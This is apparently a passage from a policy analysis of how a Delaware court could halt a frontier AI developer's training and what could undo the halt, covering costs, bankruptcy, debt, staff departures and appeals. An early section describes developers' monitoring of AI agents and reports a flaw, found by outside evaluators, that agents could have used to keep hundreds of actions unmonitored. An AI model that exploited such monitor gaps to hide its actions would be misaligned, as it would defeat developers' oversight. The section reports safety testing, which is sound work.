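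Developers' existing monitoring is designed for other purposes. OpenAI uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system checks for data theft, unauthorized access and attempts to defeat safeguards, not for training that a court has forbidden. It uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

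Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's system automatically pauses suspicious activity if staff cannot resolve the alert within 30 minutes. But OpenAI says its safety, security and research teams "are expected to pause the activity". An officer would need to know which is correct, because staff could refuse to carry out a manual pause.

In their accounts of these systems, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported how often its monitors miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The published tests give some reason for caution. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI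 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After its own tests, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of a route that takes more effort.

An officer should be able to detect a large run on known machines fairly reliably, because it would need thousands of chips and heavy network traffic for weeks. A small reinforcement learning job would be much harder to detect, and the officer might never notice a run on machines missing from the inventory.

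### The cost of idle compute

If the developer rents its 100,000 accelerators for $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $6 million a day, or $180 million over 30 days, even when idle. If half could serve customers, the 30-day cost of idle accelerators would fall by $90 million. Monitoring those customers' requests as thoroughly as OpenAI monitors its riskiest work would take computing power equal to another 10,000 accelerators, which would cost $600,000 a day.

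The $2.50 price is an assumption, and the largest developers spend far more than this example suggests. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that, or about $33 million a day, went to training, research and internal use. Idling all of this capacity for 30 days would have wasted nearly $1 billion.

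The amount of money a halt could waste is growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. That averages $194 million a day, or $5.8 billion over 30 days. A halt to training would waste less than this because much of the capacity would continue to serve customers.

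An officer could not save much by canceling contracts. Reuters reported in September that about 80% of $518 billion in planned spending was impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). But payment is due only as providers deliver the capacity, Sean notes, so an officer might persuade a provider to deliver some of it later.

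Selling more inference is a better way to reduce the loss. Anthropic has said that its customers want more compute than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent serving them. At that rate, the 50,000 accelerators in the example would bring in about $20 million a day, more than three times the rent on the whole fleet. The real figure would probably be lower, because the company might have to cut its prices to attract that much extra business, and some training clusters may be poorly suited to serving customers. But a short halt could plausibly leave a developer with more cash than it would have had otherwise.

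That advantage would not last. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's payments are fixed but its customers can leave at any time. They would have more reason to leave each time a rival released a better model. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's registration statement. It could easily afford a month of idle chips, leaving aside any loan that a halt might put in default. A smaller developer with the same kind of contracts might not survive a month.

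### Freezing a developer and running one

Freezing training means stopping the covered jobs, sealing the checkpoints and preventing new runs while existing services continue unchanged. An outside officer could probably do this for a few weeks with several cooperative administrators, a capable technical team and help from the cloud providers. The work is urgent and technical, but it requires few judgments about AI. If the staff resisted, the officer could still stop most large runs through the cloud providers, though customers would suffer.

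Running the company under a halt is much harder because the officer has to make decisions that a lawyer is poorly qualified to make. For example, the company might want to sell a model it finished just before the halt. When OpenAI tested Astra against attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lawyer would have to decide whether 91.5% was good enough, and the people best able to explain the number would be the ones who designed the test and wanted to release the model.

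Safety fixes raise the same problem. If a model on sale begins to help users build weapons, the best repair may be more reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Even if the order lets the officer approve such a repair, he or she would have to trust the company's engineers when they said that the fault was dangerous, that nothing simpler would fix it, and that the training would not also make the model more capable. Approving every such request would soon undo the halt, but refusing one might leave customers with a dangerous model.

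A custodian would depend on the company's staff even for routine security. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems during its delay, according to UNN. No outsider could learn enough in a month to decide which flaws to fix first and whether a repair might interrupt customer services.

The officer might get better advice from evaluators who already worked inside the company, because they would know the models and have less reason than the staff to favor a release. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei wants a law requiring developers to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Evaluators could advise on releases and safety fixes, but the officer would still need the company's engineers to keep the service running, since evaluating a model is a different skill from operating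 a cluster.

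## How control can be lost before the halt is over

A custodian or receiver who has stopped a training run still has to keep it stopped. The company could file for bankruptcy, or its lenders could demand early repayment. The staff could leave, or the company could leave Delaware. A higher court or a legislature could also end the halt. Most of these events take time, so they are much less likely to disrupt a halt of a few weeks than a halt of a year.

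### Who can file for bankruptcy

Chapter 11 of the federal Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while it works out a plan to pay its creditors. The company does not have to be insolvent to file. A developer under a halt could file to move control of the case from the Court of Chancery to a federal judge.

Only someone with authority to act for a company can file for bankruptcy in its name. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Price v. Gurney* (1945), a stockholder acting for the owners of about 680 of an Ohio toolmaker's 1,100 shares filed a bankruptcy petition in the company's name. He accused the directors of running the company for the bondholders. The court held that the petition had to be dismissed because Ohio law gave the directors the power to manage the company, and they had not approved the filing. This was so even though the stockholders might have won control in another court.

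If state law decides who manages a company, a court that transfers the board's powers to a receiver should also be able to transfer the power to file for bankruptcy. Two bankruptcy courts accepted this reasoning in 2026. DLA Piper's *Receivership Order precludes whiskey maker's effort to obtain bankruptcy relief* (2026) describes the case of Uncle Nearest, a distiller whose receiver held all the powers of its officers and directors. The chief executive filed for Chapter 11 anyway on March 17, and the judge dismissed the case two days later. Duane Morris' *Bankruptcy Court Holds That Receivership Order Divests Debtor's Manager of Authority* (2026) describes a California case in which a state court had suspended the managers' authority at a company building a senior living facility. The bankruptcy judge dismissed the managers' petition but noted that the receiver could have filed one or ratified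 theirs.

The appointment order has to be explicit about the board's authority, as the Third Circuit's *In re Whittaker Clark & Daniels Inc* (2026) shows. Whittaker was a New Jersey company facing thousands of claims over asbestos in its talc. After a South Carolina jury awarded one plaintiff $29 million, a judge there appointed a receiver to administer Whittaker's assets. The board filed for bankruptcy without asking him, and the Third Circuit upheld the filing because the order covered assets and did not mention the board's authority over corporate decisions. The court also doubted that South Carolina could have taken that authority from the board of a New Jersey company.

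The Third Circuit's rulings, including *Whittaker*, bind bankruptcy judges in Delaware. *Whittaker* helps an officer whom the Court of Chancery appoints over a Delaware corporation, because the order would come from the state where the company is incorporated. But it is a serious problem for an officer who controls only compute, because the directors would keep every other power, including the power to file for bankruptcy. That officer's order would need a clause giving the officer sole power to decide whether the company or its main affiliates file.

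That clause should transfer the decision to file for bankruptcy to the officer, not forbid filing. The judge in Uncle Nearest's case noted that an outright ban may conflict with federal bankruptcy law. At a halted developer, the difference between a transfer and a ban could be small. If the order tells the officer to put the halt before everything else, the company will argue that the officer can never agree to file and that the transfer is really a ban. The order should let the officer file if the company cannot pay its debts.

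The clause also has to be in the first order. In *Whittaker*, the plaintiff's lawyer drafted an order that would have stopped the company from filing for bankruptcy on its own, but the company filed the day before its comments on the draft were due (Gallo, Killian and Nelson, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The petition asked the Supreme Court in July 2026 to have the Third Circuit reconsider its decision, on the ground that a party who loses in state court may not use a federal court to attack the state court's order. If that argument succeeds, it could give a Delaware officer another defense.

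Some judges have refused to let state court orders block a bankruptcy filing. In *In Re Corporate & Leisure Event Productions, Inc* (2006), the US Bankruptcy Court for Arizona let a company's managers file for bankruptcy even though a state court had forbidden it and the receiver had removed some of them from office. The court reasoned that creditors may not use state law to keep a company out of bankruptcy. It made an exception for disputes inside a company, which would probably cover a custodian appointed under section 226 at a stockholder's request. A receiver appointed under section 322 at a business partner's request would be more like the creditors' receiver in the Arizona case.

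Creditors can also put a company into bankruptcy against its will, and neither the board nor the court-appointed officer can veto this. Under the Bankruptcy Code, creditors ordinarily must show that the company is not paying its debts, but they generally don't have to if a court has appointed a receiver or similar officer in the previous 120 days. A lender who disliked the halt could therefore use the appointment as the ground for a bankruptcy petition aimed at ending it.

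The likely warning signs are new restructuring lawyers, large advance payments to them and board meetings called at short notice. An officer who sees these signs should have a motion to dismiss ready, because speed mattered in Tennessee.

### Whether a federal judge would keep the halt

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops most lawsuits and debt collection against the company without a judge's decision. The injunction against training would still exist, but a private petitioner would need the bankruptcy court's permission to enforce it. The stay has an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so a halt won by Delaware's attorney general would be easier to enforce than one won by a stockholder.

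The officer would also lose control of the machines. The Bankruptcy Code's term "custodian" includes receivers appointed by state courts, according to Virginia CLE's *Interplay of Receivership Law with the Bankruptcy Code* (2019). Under section 543 (reproduced in vLex's *11 U.S.C. § 543*), a custodian who knows of the filing may only preserve the company's property and must deliver it to the trustee. In most Chapter 11 cases the company's managers act as trustee, so the officer would have to give the passwords and the keys to the encrypted checkpoints back to the people who had surrendered them. A receiver's legal title would not prevent this, because the bankruptcy estate includes the company's interests in property no matter who holds it.

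Managers of a company in Chapter 11 can carry on ordinary business without the judge's approval. They would say that training models is an AI developer's ordinary business, and could restart a run the same day.

The officer's best response is to ask the judge for an exception. Under FindLaw's *11 U.S.C. § 543*, the judge may leave a custodian in control if that would better serve the creditors and, at a solvent company, the stockholders. The public's interest is not part of the test. A petitioner could argue that an accident would expose the company to ruinous claims, or that a company short of cash should stop spending it on training. Creditors who expected to be repaid from the next model's revenue would disagree, and a judge would probably give their view more weight.

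Asking the court to dismiss the bankruptcy case is more likely to work. In 2023 the Third Circuit ordered the dismissal of a bankruptcy that a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary had filed to deal with talc claims, because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. That ruling binds bankruptcy judges in Delaware, so a developer with billions in the bank that filed there to escape a halt could expect the same objection. If its headquarters were in California, it might file there instead, where the ruling is not binding.

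If the halt is short, the dispute will probably be over whether the filing was valid, and the officer could win it within days. In a long halt, the company has time to become financially distressed, which would defeat the objection to the filing.

### Debt that falls due early

Borrowed money pays for many data centers. In June 2026, Cipher Mining, a data center developer, issued notes to finance its Stingray facility and agreed to supply any further money needed to finish it on time. Cipher Mining's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2026) describes the events that would put the notes in default only as "customary".

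In American bond contracts, the events of default usually include bankruptcy and the appointment of an officer to take charge of the borrower or most of its property. If a court appoints the officer over the company's objection, the company often has about 60 days to get the order lifted or suspended before it counts as a default. If the company consents, there may be no such delay. The whole debt then typically falls due at once, without a vote of the lenders. The company's other loans often have cross-default clauses, which let those lenders demand repayment too.

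A custodian for a solvent company may fall outside these clauses, because many cover only officers appointed under bankruptcy or insolvency law, which section 226 is not. A receiver under section 291 is much more likely to qualify. A receiver under section 322 is harder to classify because that section concerns disobedience of a court order, though the officer has the same title and can have the same powers as a section 291 receiver. Since the wording varies, a petitioner should read all the company's contracts before choosing which section to use.

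A loan can also fall due because of the halt's effect on the business. Uncle Nearest's credit agreement set a borrowing limit based on its assets. In January 2025 the limit was about $44 million and the company owed more than $65 million, so it had to repay over $20 million immediately. If an AI developer's loan limit depended on its revenue or the value of its chips, a long halt could lower the limit and force a similar repayment.

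The petitioner can reduce the danger by asking for an officer with authority over compute only, since the clauses usually concern most of a company's property. The officer can also ask lenders for a written waiver in the first week. Lenders may agree, because they could recover less by demanding money the company cannot pay than by waiting. Replacing the loan would be expensive. Even without a halt, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, agreed to pay 9.625% a year on notes it issued in June 2026, according to its *9.625% Senior Notes due 2032 Indenture* (2026).

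### How a solvent company could run out of cash

A hypothetical developer has $12 billion in cash and owes $8 billion on bonds that are not due for several years. Each month it takes in $2 billion and spends $2.4 billion on fixed compute bills and $0.5 billion on other costs. It loses $0.9 billion a month, but it is solvent because investors are ready to buy more stock.

A judge then orders a halt, and the investors decide to wait. Revenue holds steady for the first month and then falls by $0.1 billion a month as customers move to rivals' newer models. The last column shows what happens if the bonds fall due after 60 days. All amounts are in billions of dollars, and the example ignores interest.

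| End of month | Revenue | Bills | Cash if the bonds stay in place | Cash if the bonds fall due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 7.8 | –0.2 |

If the bonds fall due, the company would run out of money in the fourth month instead of the tenth and meet the cash-flow test for insolvency. A six-week halt would end before the 60 days had passed, while the company still had more than $10 billion in the bank.

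These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. In the example, compute costs 120% of revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs were 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later. An earlier draft of the filing supports the assumption that revenue would fall. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), Anthropic told investors in the draft that new models drive usage and revenue and that it needs a continuous series of releases to stay competitive.

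Anthropic could hold out much longer than the company in the example. One of its largest bills, for computing power from SpaceXAI, will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic has roughly $131 billion on hand, enough to cover that bill for more than three years. Its revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's figures.

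An officer should update a cash forecast every week, assume the bonds will come due on the earliest possible date, and tell the judge well before the money runs out. The judge could then shorten the halt or let the company sell more inference. Waiting until the company misses a payment would leave the decision to the bankruptcy court.

### People who leave

Staff can make a halt useless by resigning. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. He was back within five days. A court order is harder to reverse than a board vote, but engineers don't need to reverse it because they can resign and train models for someone else.

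A judge cannot make employees stay and, at least in California, could not use the appointment order to ban them from working for competitors, because state law voids almost all noncompete agreements. The order can require departing employees to return files and passwords, and trade secret law forbids them to take model weights or private code. They may still use their general skills, and an experienced researcher's skills could save a rival months of work.

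A rival may hire a whole team in a deal with the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, largely to license its models. An officer who controls transfers of weights could block the license, and the order could require the officer's consent before the company releases employees from their duty of confidentiality. If the rival recruits employees without a deal, by making them better offers, the officer can compete only with retention pay.

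An order that binds the company's affiliates would stop the company from shifting the work to them. The order is much less certain to reach a new company that the founders start with outside money, although they would still have to leave the weights behind.

| Departure | Warning sign | Can the order forbid it? | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees resign | Key engineers stop accepting long assignments | No | Offer retention pay and train substitutes |
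| A rival hires a team | Several people from one group resign together | Only the company's part in a deal | Refuse to license weights or waive confidentiality |
| Work moves to an affiliate | New contracts or staff transfers at a small subsidiary | Yes, if the company controls the affiliate | Freeze the affiliate's compute purchases |
| Founders start a new company | Founders meet investors or register a company | Mostly no | Protect the weights, code and trade secrets |
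| The company leaves Delaware | A board resolution or notice of a stockholder vote | Yes, once the order is in force | Ask the judge to cancel the vote |

The length of the halt matters more for staff departures than for any other failure. Most engineers would probably not give up unvested stock because of a six-week pause. If they expected to train no models for two years, many would look for another job in the first month.

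### Moving the company to another state

A company can leave Delaware with only a board resolution and a stockholder vote, and stockholders who object have little chance of stopping the move in advance. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court let TripAdvisor's board and controlling stockholder move the company to Nevada without having to prove that the move was fair to the other stockholders.

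The vote might be a formality at a company with a controlling stockholder. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a single founders' share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters at Anthropic after it lists. If a move counts as one of those matters, the founders could carry the vote alone, but they would still need approval from the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its members.

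Under *Whittaker*, the timing of a move matters. If a company left Delaware before the appointment, its new state's law would govern its internal affairs. A Delaware officer would then have the same weakness as the receiver from South Carolina, and would have to ask a court in the new state for recognition and help. If the company left afterward, it would remain subject to the orders already made against it, as TransPerfect did when it moved to Nevada, but it would have new arguments about the officer's powers.

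A petitioner should ask for a temporary order against reincorporation on the day of filing, before asking for anything else, because a private company whose main owners agree can collect their written consents and file the papers in a day. A listed company must give its stockholders notice of a vote, which gives the petitioner a few weeks to react.

### Appeals and stays

The company would appeal as soon as the judge ordered the halt, and would ask for a stay, which suspends an order until the appeal is over. In deciding whether to grant one, Delaware judges consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the company would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and whether it would serve the public interest.

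Both sides could claim irreparable harm. The company would say that it could never recover its lost lead, and the petitioner would say that no court can undo a finished training run. Even a one-month stay might let the company finish the run, and winning the appeal would then be of little use to the petitioner. If the judge grants a stay, the petitioner should ask for a condition barring the company from training past a specified checkpoint.

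A short halt could end before the appeal was decided, in which case the company would have served all of it even if it later won. The TransPerfect sale order was on appeal for less than three months in 2018, but the earlier appeal over the custodian's appointment took much longer.

### New laws

Delaware's legislators can change the rules faster than many appeals finish. After several court rulings against controlling stockholders, including one that canceled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, some companies left the state and others threatened to. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 on February 17, 2025, and the governor signed it 36 days later, on March 25. The law made deals with controlling stockholders easier to protect from lawsuits and narrowed the records that stockholders can inspect. The year before, legislators took about five months to reverse a ruling that limited the power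 a company could give a stockholder by contract.

Delaware collects a large share of its revenue from companies incorporated there, so a developer that threatened to leave, and persuaded others to do the same, would have considerable influence over the legislature. The legislature could add a sentence to section 226 or section 322 forbidding a court-appointed officer to shut down a lawful line of business. Senate Bill 21 spared lawsuits already pending when it was introduced, but a future bill might not, and an order that controls future conduct is more exposed to a change in the law than an award of money.

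The federal government currently opposes slowing AI. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A halt under Delaware's corporation law would be a less obvious target because that law applies to every kind of business. But the government could still support the company's request for a stay and argue that the halt helps foreign competitors.

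The company would make the same argument about its American rivals. On thezvi's reading of its stock market filing, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its own research.

Congress could end the halt by passing a law, since a valid federal law overrides a state court's order. The president cannot cancel such an order alone and would need a statute or a ruling from a federal judge. Congress rarely passes a contested law within six weeks, but a halt of several years would last through at least one election and give opponents repeated chances to pass such a law.
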